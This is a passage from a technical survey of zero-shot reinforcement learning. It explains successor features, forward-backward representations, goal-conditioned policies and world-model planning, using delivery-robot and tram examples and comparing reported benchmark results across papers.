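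Borsa and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a traveller who arrives in a city. One café serves excellent coffee and no food, with features (1, 0), and one restaurant serves excellent food and no coffee, with features (0, 1). Five other places serve both, but searching for them carries a small penalty. Suppose the agent has stored one policy for people who want only coffee and one for people who want only food. After the search, both policies would still go to the café or the restaurant, so searching appears only to reduce the reward and GPI never selects it. A traveller with weights (0.71, 0.71) therefore gets 0.71. If searching subtracts 0.05 from each feature, the best mixed place would have given about 0.93. This is the case of two unusual decisions in a row. The universal network was trained on z values between the two extremes and quickly came close to the best possible result.

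A larger test gave the opposite result. An agent moved through a three-dimensional room full of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, seeing only camera images. It trained on four tasks, each rewarding one kind of object, with z drawn close to the weights of these tasks. Borsa and colleagues then tested it on new combinations of the tasks, some with negative weights. GPI over the four training policies did better than setting z = w. Adding w to the candidates sometimes made the results worse, probably because the network's predictions for w were unreliable and GPI chose actions based on the errors. When they drew z from a wider range, setting z = w did almost as well as GPI.

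If the delivery robot's developer trains the network with only mild penalties for noise, Tomas can still enter his own weights, but the network will have had little training on the policy he gets.

### Which quantities to record

*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) points out that r = φ · w can represent any reward if the developer makes that reward one of the features. But this requires knowing the reward before training. People who specify objectives after training can only choose rewards that are weighted sums of the features already in φ.

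The simplest set of features is a list of events that the developer thinks people may care about, such as parcels and noise. Users can understand the list and set their own weights, but they can express only trade-offs among its entries. A feature's inputs also matter. *A Case for Representation-Based Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, by Bagot, Mets and colleagues, describes two squares that lead to the same final square, one with a reward of +1 and the other with −1. A feature that depends only on the arrival state has the same value for both moves. Similarly, a robot that records only which doorstep it reached has no record of whether it came noisily over the gravel or quietly across the grass. Bagot and colleagues prefer features that depend on both the state and the action.

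A developer who already has a set of tasks can use their rewards as the features. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues show that if the rewards include enough independent weighted sums of the hidden features behind the tasks, we can recover those features from the rewards, so the rewards can express every objective that the hidden features can. With rewards as features, each entry of ψ is an ordinary action value for one of the tasks, which makes training more stable. However, users can only ask for weighted sums of the known task rewards. Bagot and colleagues give the example of an agent that learned to reach red and green boxes, where no weighted sum of the two rewards expresses the goal of reaching a blue box.

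Being able to express an objective also doesn't guarantee a useful policy for it. Suppose the developer replaces every reward of +1 with −1 in the room with four kinds of object. Users can still express all the same objectives by choosing negative weights, but the optimal policy for each training task is now to stand still and collect nothing. Barreto and colleagues note that GPI over such policies will probably not do well for someone who wants balloons. They leave open how to choose a set of tasks whose policies combine well.

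Developers can instead have a network learn the features, but the obvious method of adjusting φ and ψ together to satisfy the Bellman equation fails because the network can satisfy it by making both constant. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that the training error is zero whenever both are constant and φ = (1 − γ)ψ. With γ = 0.9, the network could output φ = 0.1 and ψ = 1 in every state, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. Its predictions would be perfect, but users could not express any preference because every state would have the same features.

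To prevent this collapse, φ must also be trained on some other task. Bagot and colleagues trained it to predict rewards, reconstruct the current state and predict the next state, and they kept the training of ψ from changing φ. Without that separation, the agent did not learn its training tasks properly. They compared these learned features with using the task rewards themselves as features, on a simulated arm that had learned to reach five targets. On eight new targets, both sets of features did about equally well. On eight tasks that rewarded high or low joint speeds, only the learned features worked, because the task rewards were based on distances to targets, and no combination of those distances gives the joint speed.

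This was a favourable test because the arm's state was just four numbers, two of them speeds, and a network that must reconstruct all four can hardly leave out the speeds. With camera images, a small detail that matters to a user may contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction error. Reconstruction also ensures only that φ contains the information, not that a weighted sum can extract it. And because learned features have no names, a user usually has to supply scored examples instead of setting the weights directly.

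Chua and colleagues avoid reconstruction by training ψ · w to match ordinary action values and separately fitting w so that φ · w predicts the reward. Constant features cannot predict rewards that vary. In tests on mazes and simulated robot control, the method matched or outperformed more complicated ones, and requirements such as reconstruction sometimes slowed learning. But training again needs task rewards, and nothing trains the features to record what those rewards ignore, so the method doesn't help Vera if nobody scored battery wear during training.

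In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) asked which features give the best average result when the rewards are unknown. He considered random rewards for reaching a single state, random rewards spread over all states, and a few random rewards scattered among the states, and found that the same features are best for all three. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, these are the leading eigenfunctions of M + M*, where M counts discounted visits under a reference policy and M* describes the same process backwards in time. An eigenfunction is a pattern over states that M + M* only rescales.

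These patterns capture short-range detail when γ is close to 0 and differences that persist over long journeys, such as which side of town the robot is on, when γ is close to 1. With γ close to 1, a short list of features would therefore leave out the difference between two neighbouring doorsteps, even if that difference is all one customer cares about. The result holds only approximately and for policies close to the reference policy, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the features. Still, the result may explain why forward-backward representations and a related method based on one-step transitions work well, since these two come closest to the optimum among the methods in an earlier comparison.

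Ollivier also proves that developers cannot tell which set of features is better by checking how well the resulting values satisfy the Bellman equation on new tasks. Under his assumptions, the average error depends only on the number of independent features. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that when φ and ψ have separate training objectives, the chosen features are not guaranteed to be easy to predict over time. A recent method, TD-JEPA, reduces this problem by training φ and ψ together with a single objective.

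### What a weighted sum leaves out

Even with the right features, some people have goals that no weights can describe. Suppose Tomas wants as many parcels as possible with at most three noise events on average. In the table above, the best entry within this limit is (6, 3). With a weight of 1 on parcels and −n on noise, it is worth 6 − 3n. It beats (5, 1) only if n is below 0.5, and it beats (10, 8) only if n is above 0.8, so no value of n makes it the best entry.

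If Tomas means an average, the robot can do better by choosing at random between (5, 1), with probability 5/7, and (10, 8), with probability 2/7. This gives an average of three noise events and about 6.4 parcels. But if the limit applies to each day, this mixture breaks it on about two days out of seven. Successor features cannot distinguish a policy that meets the limit every day from one that meets it only on average, because they store only averages. Leaving discounting aside, a policy that causes exactly three noise events every day has the same ψ as one that causes none on half the days and six on the others.

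A threshold within a single step is easier to handle. Suppose a feature records the loudness of a sound from 0 to 4. A weight on loudness treats two sounds of level 2 as equal to one of level 4, although a neighbour may not notice level 2 at all. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a method that stores how often each combination of feature values will occur, with the usual discounting. A user can then attach any reward to any combination, such as 0 for levels up to 3 and −10 for level 4. The difficulty is that ten features with five levels each have nearly ten million combinations. The method also cannot handle limits on daily totals, because the stored frequencies are averages.

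For a daily limit, the developer can add a counter to the state for the noise events the robot has caused that day, and a new feature that marks every event after the third. A large negative weight on this feature then penalises exactly what Tomas objects to. Other conditions on history need a similar record, such as the passenger's wish to take the same road in the morning and the evening.

Each such record multiplies the number of states. The four-room experiment already needed these records, because an object disappears once the agent picks it up. With twelve objects, the state had to distinguish 2¹² = 4,096 combinations at every position. The agents received their position and twelve yes-or-no entries, and estimated ψ as a weighted sum of these inputs, which took less memory than storing each combination separately. But each entry adds a fixed amount to such a sum, whatever the others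 are. If a visit to the florist counts only after one to the bakery, the estimate also needs an input for that combination.

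## Forward–backward representations: learning the features as well

A robot that uses successor features can serve only the objectives that its developer's features can express, and those features did not cover Vera's battery wear. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) returned to predicting visits to states, as the driverless car's table M does, and trained networks to compress those predictions. The networks learn features as they learn the compressed form, so nobody has to choose the features by hand.

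### Counting visits in a continuous world

For a delivery robot whose position varies continuously, the chance of stopping at one exact point is zero, so a count of visits to each point is useless. The *successor measure* counts visits to regions instead:

M(s, a, X) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ is in X), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here the robot takes action a in state s and follows a policy π afterwards. X can be any set of states, such as all positions within a metre of the florist's door. If each region is a single state, M is the car's table again, with a separate row for each first action. (Touati and Ollivier also count the actions taken in X, so that rewards can depend on actions. The formulas here leave this out.)

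A network cannot list every region, but it can learn a density m(s, a, s′), which is the policy's discounted visits to s′ divided by ρ(s′), the share of the log recorded at s′. Thus M = m × ρ. The car that takes the café road has 0.75 discounted visits to the office. If 30% of the log comes from the office, the density there is 0.75/0.3 = 2.5.

A *forward-backward representation* splits this density into two learned lists of d numbers each:

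m(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′).

F describes what follows the current state, and B describes how a state can be reached. The task vector z, another list of d numbers, selects the policy. In each state, the policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. F depends on z because different policies lead to different states, but B is the same for all policies.

### Why an average of B is enough

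Suppose the factorisation is exact for every z. To find the value of a first action under π_z, we multiply each state's visits by its reward and add:

Q(s, a) = Σ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z) · E[B(s′) r(s′)],

where the sum runs over all states s′ (an integral in a continuous world) and E is the average over the log. F does not depend on s′, so it comes out of the sum. The reward affects the value only through the list z_r = E[B(s′) r(s′)].

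If the robot follows the policy whose task vector is z_r, the true value of each action under that policy is F(s, a, z_r) · z_r. The policy already takes the action that maximizes this product, so in every state it takes the action with the highest value under that same policy. Only an optimal policy has this property. The argument works for any bounded reward and doesn't assume that the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features.

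The car's world is so small that three dimensions are enough for an exact solution. Let B(café) be (0, 1/ρ(café), 0), and likewise for home and the office. The shares ρ cancel in the average, so z_r is the passenger's list of rewards: (0, 8, 1) for Ines and (0, −4, 4) for Karl. F holds the visits from home, which are (1, 0.25, 0.75) by the café road and (1, 0, 1) by the bypass. The dot products of F and z_r for the café road and the bypass are 2.75 and 1 for Ines, and 2 and 4 for Karl. The car therefore takes the café road for Ines and the bypass for Karl, using the same F and B for both.

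### The training loop

Each training step draws a recorded transition from s to s₁ under action a, an unrelated state s′ from the same log, and a random task vector z. The algorithm finds the action a₁ with the highest F(s₁, a₁, z) · z, in practice with a slightly softened maximum. It then adjusts F and B to reduce

½ [F(s, a, z) · B(s′) − γ F̄(s₁, a₁, z) · B̄(s′)]² − F(s, a, z) · B(s).

The squared part makes the predicted visits to s′ from the present state match γ times those from the next state. Setting F and B to zero everywhere would minimize this part alone. The subtracted part prevents this by raising the prediction for the state the robot is in now. For a finite table, setting the derivative to zero makes m(s, a, s′) equal to the average of γ m̄(s₁, a₁, s′) over next states, plus 1/ρ(s) when s′ is s. Multiplying that last term by ρ(s) gives one visit, so this is the recursion used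 to learn M in the car example. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the training target from moving at every step.

Another penalty keeps the entries of B uncorrelated and equal in scale across the log. Otherwise, the networks could double B and halve F without changing any prediction.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method on mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman. On the arm and the game, success at reaching random goals rose with d, and the best setting matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. The same model could also avoid forbidden places that were specified only after training. To do this, the experimenters set z to B(goal) minus a multiple of B for each forbidden place.

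### What a limited number of dimensions loses

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that an exact factorisation for every reward needs the number of dimensions, d, to be at least the number of state–action pairs. No finite d is enough in a continuous world, so the networks learn an approximation that loses part of each person's reward.

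An appendix to *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* shows that if F is trained fully for a given B, the policy is optimal for the weighted sum of B's entries that comes closest to the person's reward over the log. Under the real reward, the policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between that sum and the real reward. The restriction to weighted sums therefore returns, though training now chooses the features. When the entries of B are uncorrelated and equal in scale, F holds the successor features of B.

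Some families of objectives need only a few dimensions. Suppose a tram on a ring of twelve stops can go forward, go back or wait. In a construction that follows Touati and Ollivier, B places each stop on a clock face, and F(s, a, z) is the clock position of the stop that action a leads to. When the tram is at stop 3 and the goal is stop 5, going forward scores cos 30° = 0.87, waiting scores 0.5 and going back scores 0. Two dimensions are enough to reach any stop on a ring of any length, although Touati and Ollivier could not show that training finds this solution.

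But suppose a passenger is equally happy with stop 0 or stop 6. These stops are opposite each other on the clock face, so their positions cancel and z is (0, 0). Every action scores zero, so the tram behaves as it would for a passenger with no preference.

Fine detail tends to disappear before large-scale patterns. In a four-room maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, and its value map was visibly blurrier than with d = 75. A developer who knows that rewards will depend only on position can train B on position alone, which leaves more room for detail. B can then express any function of position, given enough dimensions, but this again excludes a user like Vera.

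### Where the invented objectives come in

The log contains no rewards, but each random z corresponds to a reward function. When the entries of B are uncorrelated and equal in scale, the reward r(s) = B(s) · z has z as its task vector. Drawing z and training the policy to maximise F · z therefore trains it on a random weighted sum of the learned features, which is why Di Ventura and colleagues class the method as pseudo reward-free. Touati and Ollivier draw z from a rescaled Gaussian distribution, and suggest using the expected distribution of real task vectors if the developer has one. The choice of distribution affects B as well as the policies, because B has to fit the states those policies visit.

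It also makes training circular, because F determines the policy, which in turn determines what F should predict. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard proof of convergence fails for this reason, which leaves open whether training converges. They also trained the method on a world with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answer. After 100,000 steps, the visit densities still had an error of about 0.04.

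Their remedy, *one-step FB*, removes z from F and takes the next action a₁ from the log. F and B then describe only the behaviour that produced the log. On the three-state world, all the errors they tracked fell to 10⁻⁷ or below within 40,000 steps. For a new objective, the robot chooses the action that would be best if it then followed the logged behaviour. This is generalised policy improvement with a single stored policy, so it can miss a plan that needs two unusual decisions in a row.

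### Searching for the policy at the end

*Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues, 2024) avoids invented objectives without tying the model to one behaviour. It uses the fact that the visits of every possible policy obey the same linear equations, because whatever enters a state has to come from somewhere.

A version of their two-state example shows how this helps. A robot starts at a depot, and at each step it either waits or moves between the depot and a customer. Let γ = 0.5, and let w₁ and w₂ be the shares of discounted time that it spends waiting at the depot and at the customer. Whatever the policy, the remaining shares are

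leaving the depot: (1 − w₁ − 0.5w₂)/1.5
leaving the customer: (0.5 − 0.5w₁ − w₂)/1.5.

Two numbers, w₁ and w₂, therefore describe each policy. Someone who wants the robot at the customer searches for the values that maximize its time there without making any share negative. This search is the only step that uses the objective. The solution is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5, which means the robot leaves the depot at once and then waits at the customer.

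Agarwal and colleagues write the successor measure as M = Φw + b, where Φ and b are the same for all policies and only the weights w differ. They learn all three with the forward-backward loss, replacing F · B with Φw + b and choosing the next action with a random policy. A random seed determines that policy's action in every state. If M is stored exactly in a table, a few sufficiently different policies are enough to determine Φ and b, so training need not include a good policy. A learned approximation is less reliable, because the weights of a good policy may be far from those of the random policies used in training.

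The drawback is that when a person states an objective, the system must search for the best w while keeping every predicted visit count non-negative. In a large world, it can enforce this only through a penalty. Agarwal and colleagues also say it is unclear how many dimensions Φ needs.

The method averaged 619 to 689 points out of 1,000 on three of four simulated bodies and 514 on the fourth, beating forward-backward representations by 40 to 94 points on each. But Di Ventura and colleagues note that when actions are continuous, as they are for these bodies, the method becomes a way of learning features for universal successor features. The gains therefore come from a version that does train on invented objectives.

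### Predicting features of the future

Forward-backward training compares pairs of states drawn from the log, most of which have little to do with each other. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, predict features of the future directly. One network, e, compresses the robot's observation into a short list. Another produces the basic features φ, and a predictor T estimates their discounted totals. The loss is

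‖T(e(s), a, z) − φ(s₁) − γ T̄(e(s₁), a₁, z)‖²,

with a₁ chosen by the policy for z. This is the recursion for successor features, with T in the role of ψ. The step that trains e and T holds φ fixed. A mirrored loss trains φ, using another predictor that takes φ(s) and estimates future values of e, so each network has to keep what helps to predict the other. As before, the policy maximises T · z for random z, which makes this method pseudo reward-free too.

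Training φ and its totals together can make both constant. Bagatella and colleagues prove that features that vary at the start keep varying in an idealised version where the predictors are always optimal for the current e and φ. Their practical algorithm adds the same kind of penalty that forward-backward training puts on B. Separate theorems link the method to the successor measure, but the main versions assume that the robot is as likely to move from s to s′ as from s′ to s, which is not true on a one-way street.

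The gain is largest when the robot sees only camera images: the method averaged 629 points on four simulated bodies, against 456 for forward-backward representations. When both received direct measurements of the body, they scored 661 and 648. The method requires training two encoders and two predictors alongside the policy, although a simpler variant with one of each also did fairly well.

Jajoo and colleagues simplify the feature learning further. Their method, *regularised latent-dynamics prediction*, encodes a state as φ(s₀), applies a learned model to the next five recorded actions, and compares the predicted encodings h₁ to h₅ with the actual ones:

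Σ ‖hₜ − φ̄(sₜ)‖² + λ ‖E[φφᵀ] − I‖².

The λ term makes the features uncorrelated. Without it, the encodings of different states grew more alike during training, which reduced the range of rewards that users could express. Even λ = 0.01 improved the results significantly.

This loss uses only actions in the log, whereas forward-backward training evaluates actions chosen by π_z that may never appear there, and the resulting errors can damage B. Jajoo and colleagues' features outperformed every alternative they tested on five of six datasets with thin coverage. After learning the features, the developer freezes φ and trains successor features and policies over random task vectors, so invented objectives still shape the behaviour. On the thin datasets, all the compared methods also needed a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. This penalty can keep Karl on the café road.

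### How far to trust the reported gains

Published work compares each of the four alternatives with forward-backward representations on the same two simulated bodies. The table gives average scores out of 1,000, all from direct measurements of the body.

| Alternative | Source | Walker: alternative | Walker: forward-backward | Four-legged robot: alternative | Four-legged robot: forward-backward |
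|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proto successor measures | Agarwal and colleagues | 689 | 595 | 619 | 569 |
| TD-JEPA | Bagatella and colleagues | 785 | 812 | 691 | 596 |
| Latent-dynamics prediction | Jajoo and colleagues | 624 | 764 | 613 | 554 |
| One-step FB | Zheng and colleagues | 379 | 400 | 645 | 246 |

Every alternative beat forward-backward representations on the four-legged robot. On the walker, forward-backward representations won three of the four comparisons. But their walker score ranges from 400 to 812 across studies, a wider spread than the gap between methods in any walker comparison. The studies used different implementations, training budgets and numbers of dimensions. TD-JEPA's walker score also varied, from 785 in its developers' tests to 316 when Zheng and colleagues reimplemented it.

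A developer therefore learns little from comparing scores across these papers. TD-JEPA had a large advantage on camera images, and latent-dynamics prediction had a large advantage on thin data, so each is worth trying in those conditions and comparing with a well-tuned forward-backward model trained on the same log.

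## Goal-conditioned policies and planning in a learned world model

Successor features and forward-backward representations predict where a policy leads and then score the result under each person's reward. Two other methods can also serve many people from one round of training. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a desired state as an extra input and tries to reach it, so a user specifies that state instead of a reward. A planner stores only the effects of single actions and searches for a good sequence of actions once a user has stated an objective.

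### Learning to reach any state

A *universal value function* is a single network that estimates the best achievable value for any reward it receives as input. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that the hard part is describing the reward to the network, because the space of rewards is far too large to feed in directly. If every task is to reach some state, the goal state can serve as the task vector that describes the reward.

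The usual reward is −1 for every step until the robot arrives. Without discounting, the best achievable value is minus the number of steps on the shortest route, so a florist's door twelve steps away has a value of −12.

Early in training, a robot that sets out for the florist will usually end up somewhere else, such as the bakery. The trip teaches it little about reaching the florist, but it is an example of how to reach the bakery. *Hindsight relabelling* makes use of such trips by replacing the intended goal in the record with a state that the robot did reach. Any state in the trip can be the goal for any earlier state, so a trip of 90 steps contains 4,095 pairs of states that each give an example of reaching a goal.

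The simplest way to use these examples is to copy the action that preceded each success, but this copies every detour too. In *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024) instead learn a value function V from them. For each recorded move from s to s′ and each goal g, they shift V(s, g) towards −1 + γV(s′, g). They penalise underestimates more than overestimates, so V is biased towards the value of the quickest continuation in the data.

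Contrastive learning instead uses the same trips to train a classifier to tell whether a state came later in the same trip or from a random place in the log. For the driverless car on the café road, with γ = 0.5, the office accounts for 0.75 of the car's 2 discounted visits, or 37.5%, and for 30% of the log. With equal numbers of true and random pairs, the ideal classifier gives the office odds of 0.375/0.3 = 1.25 of having come from later in the same trip. These odds equal the visit density from forward-backward training multiplied by 1 − γ. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* that what the classifier learns is directly linked to the value of reaching a goal, so a policy can be trained on it.

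### Travel time as distance

Park and colleagues turn travel time into geometry. They train a network φ that places each state at a point, so that the straight-line distance between two points equals the smallest number of steps between the two states. They call this a *Hilbert representation*. They then train a policy to move in any direction z, with the reward

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

where z is a random direction of length 1. To send the robot to a goal, a user sets z to the direction from φ(s) to φ(g).

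Park and colleagues prove that this policy takes a shortest route if 4ε + δ < 1, where ε is the largest error in any distance and δ measures how far the policy's movements stray from the ideal direction. Even with perfect movements, the guarantee holds only if every distance is accurate to within a quarter of a step, which is hard to achieve when journeys take hundreds of steps.

Some worlds do not allow such accuracy. Straight-line distance is the same in both directions, but travel time on a one-way street is not. Straight-line distances also cannot match the number of steps between stops on a two-way ring of four tram stops. Stops 0 and 2 are two steps apart, and stops 1 and 3 are each one step from both, so each must lie exactly halfway between stops 0 and 2. Stops 1 and 3 would then be at the same point, although they are two steps apart.

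Because errors matter more on long journeys, Park and colleagues also let the robot aim for a halfway point. For each state in a sample of recorded states, the robot compares the distance to itself with the distance to the goal and takes the longer one. It then picks the state for which that longer distance is smallest. It can repeat this to halve the remaining distance again. In the two largest simulated mazes, aiming for halfway points raised the success rate from 21% to 59% and from 22% to 51%. A method built only for reaching goals scored 41% and 42%, and forward-backward representations scored zero. In a simulated kitchen, the halfway points slightly reduced the scores.

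The same policy can serve a general reward if software fits z to scored examples, but this again limits rewards to weighted sums of features. For this purpose, Park and colleagues got better results by rewarding the robot's position relative to the average, (φ(s) − φ̄) · z, than by rewarding each movement. This is probably because rewards for movements, ignoring discounting, add up to the displacement from start to finish, so they depend on where the robot ends up but not on how long it stays there.

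### What a destination leaves out

A goal state cannot express a trade-off between path length and noise when both paths end in the same state. Suppose the gravel path to the florist's door takes eight steps and causes three noise events, while the grass path takes ten steps and causes none. Noor and Tomas both name the florist's door as their goal, so the robot takes the shorter gravel path for both. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and Noor assigns a penalty of 0.2 to each noise event, Noor's total is 8.6 for the gravel and 10 for the grass. Tomas assigns a penalty of 1 to each noise event, so his total is 11 for the gravel and 10 for the grass, and he would prefer the grass.

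It cannot express a rate either. If Noor wants four parcels delivered every hour, no single state satisfies the request, and a robot that has reached its goal has nothing left to do. A developer could add the time and the number of deliveries to the state, so that "forty parcels by six o'clock" can be part of a goal. But a full state also specifies the robot's position and battery charge, which Noor may not care about.

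Tomas might also want the robot to stay away from his gate. Naming another place as the goal does not ensure this, because the shortest route there may pass the gate.

These limits matter when researchers compare methods on ordinary rewards. For tasks such as walking, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, gave a goal-conditioned agent the highest-scoring example state as its goal. That state is one moment of a stride, so an agent can reach it without continuing to walk.

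### Prices for destinations and codes for rewards

Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022), in *World Value Functions*, let a user put a price on each destination. Their agent treats every state in which an episode can end as a possible goal. While learning one task, it receives that task's rewards, plus a large penalty for finishing anywhere except the goal it is currently practising. It therefore learns what each journey costs. For a new user, the value of heading for a goal g is

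value of heading for g in the old task − old reward for finishing at g + new reward for finishing at g.

The agent heads for the goal with the highest total. Suppose each step subtracts 0.1 from a goal's total, and the bakery is 10 steps away and the florist 40, so the journeys subtract 1 and 4. Someone who values the bakery at 6 and the florist at 10 gets totals of 5 and 6, so the agent goes to the florist. If that person raises the bakery's value to 8, its total becomes 7 and the agent goes there instead.

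In a grid of four rooms, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent to reach the middle of either of two rooms. It could then go to any hallway, or to the bottom edge, without further learning. The proofs assume that actions are deterministic and that tasks differ only in their rewards for finishing, so Tomas can change the reward for reaching the florist but not the penalty for noise on the way.

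*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* presents a method, functional reward encoding, that accepts rewards for any state. It trains an encoder to compress scored states into a task vector z, and a second network to predict the scores of other states from z. A penalty on the information in z favors encodings that keep the overall pattern and drop accidental details. When the system averages B, the tram passenger who is happy with stop 0 or stop 6 gets a task vector of zero. A learned encoder doesn't have to average, so it can keep the two stops distinct.

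Functional encoding needed 32 scored states per task, whereas successor features and forward-backward representations received 5,120. Across a maze, a kitchen and two simulated bodies, it averaged 57 points out of 100, compared with 24 for forward-backward representations and 18 for successor features. But when the objective was a running speed, forward-backward representations scored 64 and 51 on the two bodies, while functional encoding scored 34 and 20.

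A small sample can also miss a rare reward. If a reward is non-zero in one state out of a hundred, 32 randomly chosen states all score zero with probability 0.99³², or about 72%. The range of objectives also depends on the invented rewards used in training. Agents trained on all three kinds of invented reward scored higher in total than agents trained on fewer kinds with the same budget, but the developers chose the mixture by hand and know of no principle that makes it the best.

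### What a goal-reaching agent must have learned

Zhu mentions that some researchers think a policy implicitly contains a world model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues makes this idea precise, because its proof includes a procedure for extracting the model from the policy.

Suppose we want to know how often the bypass jams, but can see only what the car would do first for a given goal. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can sound the horn, then take the bypass 50 times and meet at most k jams, or it can flash its lights, then take the bypass 50 times and meet more than k jams. A competent agent picks the option that is more likely to succeed. If the true chance of a jam is ¼, it flashes its lights for k = 5 and sounds the horn for k = 40. Its choice switches at k = 12, so we can estimate the chance as 12/50 = 0.24 without the car making any trips.

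The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed world with at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent must choose its actions without randomness, but its success rate may fall short of the best possible by any fraction δ below 1. The larger the shortfall, the longer the goals needed to recover an accurate model. A second theorem shows that nothing can be recovered from the policy of an agent that is good only at producing immediate results, because such a policy can be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

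Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and do not see the full state. A randomising agent reveals less, so the error bound is looser. For an event with an even chance, a shortfall of at most 10% and goals made of 101 sub-goals, the bound is about 0.12, against 0.07 for an agent that does not randomise. Cifuentes also shows that the result only requires competence at choosing between two sequences of sub-goals. The choice in the jam example is much wider, because each option covers every order in which the jams could occur.

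Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The recovered model's average error still shrank at the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0067, nearly seven times that probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still encode almost nothing about the accident that one user most wants to avoid. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. Training a model directly is simpler for a developer who wants to plan.

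### Training a model and searching it

Sobal and colleagues train such a model on recorded trips, without rewards. An encoder h turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and a predictor f predicts the next list from the current one and an action. Training reduces the squared distance between each predicted list and the encoding of the image that followed. As with learned successor features, the encoder could minimize this distance by giving every image the same encoding, so additional terms in the training objective keep the encodings varied.

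When a user supplies an image of a goal, the planner looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

‖h(goal) − ẑ₁‖ + ‖h(goal) − ẑ₂‖ + … + ‖h(goal) − ẑ_H‖,

where ẑₜ is the predicted encoding after t steps and H is the planning horizon. It tries many random sequences in the model, shifts its search towards those with low costs and tries again. The robot carries out the beginning of the best plan, often just one action, and then plans again from what it observes. Engineers call this *model predictive control*.

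To serve another user, the planner only needs a different cost function. This could add a penalty for each predicted noise event for Tomas, or subtract an amount for each parcel predicted to be delivered within the horizon for Noor. However, the cost has to be computable from the predicted encodings, so planning does not help Vera if they carry no information about battery wear.

### Six methods on the same trips

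Sobal and colleagues compared this planner with five other methods on 23 reward-free datasets. In one test, the agent had to move between two rooms connected by a door. All the methods trained on 3 million recorded moves. The table gives the percentage of goals reached.

| Method | Some recorded trips use the door | No recorded trip uses the door |
|---|---|---|
| Copying successful actions | 86 | 8 |
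| Contrastive learning | 89 | 15 |
| Goal-conditioned values | 94 | 22 |
| Goal-conditioned values with sub-goals | 96 | 26 |
| Hilbert representation | 100 | 100 |
| Planning | 80 | 34 |

Planning did worst on the good data, probably because the world model learns only the effects of actions, so skilful routes in the data do not help it. When the data contained no trips through the door, the four goal-conditioned methods mostly failed. Hindsight relabelling takes goals from the same trip, so these methods were never trained to reach a goal in the other room. They failed for the same reason when recorded trips lasted only 16 steps, since the hardest journeys take about 90. Drawing training goals from other trips did not help. The Hilbert policy learns directions instead of destinations, and short trips are enough to learn directions.

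Planning was better when data were scarce, reaching almost half of the goals after training on a few thousand moves. It could also be used to avoid a target, which goal-conditioned methods by definition cannot do. Sobal and colleagues tested avoidance by adding a second agent that chased the first through the rooms. They reversed the sign of the planner's cost, so that it maximised the distance to the pursuer, and reversed the direction vector of the Hilbert policy. The planner escaped more often than the Hilbert policy and kept further away from the pursuer.

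The methods differed most in mazes with new walls. Every method reached at least 97% of its goals in a single familiar maze, but after training on just five layouts, only the planner could find its way through unfamiliar ones. A plausible reason is that a wall stops the agent in the same way wherever the wall is placed, so the predictor remains accurate, whereas a policy has learned routes that no longer exist. The experiments used small simulated worlds without random events and did not test forward-backward representations.

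### Planning on real robots

Recordings of robots are far scarcer than internet video, so developers at Meta train first on video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their encodings. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings that included the robot's actions. Given images of the intermediate goals, the system grasped unfamiliar objects and moved them to new places, using robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data.

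In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) enlarged the predictor to as many as 8 billion parameters and trained it on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 types of robot. Their system can plan towards a single image of the final state. As training computation increased, prediction error fell along a regular curve and planning succeeded more often. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters could solve tasks that required handling objects. Smaller models often grasped the object, then accidentally opened the gripper and dropped it.

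A world model's performance depends on the form of its predictions as well as on its size. In a simulated robot-arm test, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a success rate of 86.1% for a model organised around objects, against 35.2% for the successor to V-JEPA 2. On placing objects, the two models scored 76.7% and 0%.

All three systems plan towards images, so the limits of a goal state apply to them too. The RoboJEPA planner compares only the last predicted frame with the goal image, so how the robot gets there does not affect the plan's score. The comparison also covers the whole scene, so a user who wants a cup moved cannot indicate that the position of the spoon is unimportant. These limits come from the objective function, not the predictor, but a different function would need some way to read noise or damage from the encodings. Assran and colleagues chose a training method that ignores unpredictable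 details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Someone who wants the robot to spare the seedlings in a flower bed may care about that kind of detail.

### Growing errors, tempting errors and slow decisions

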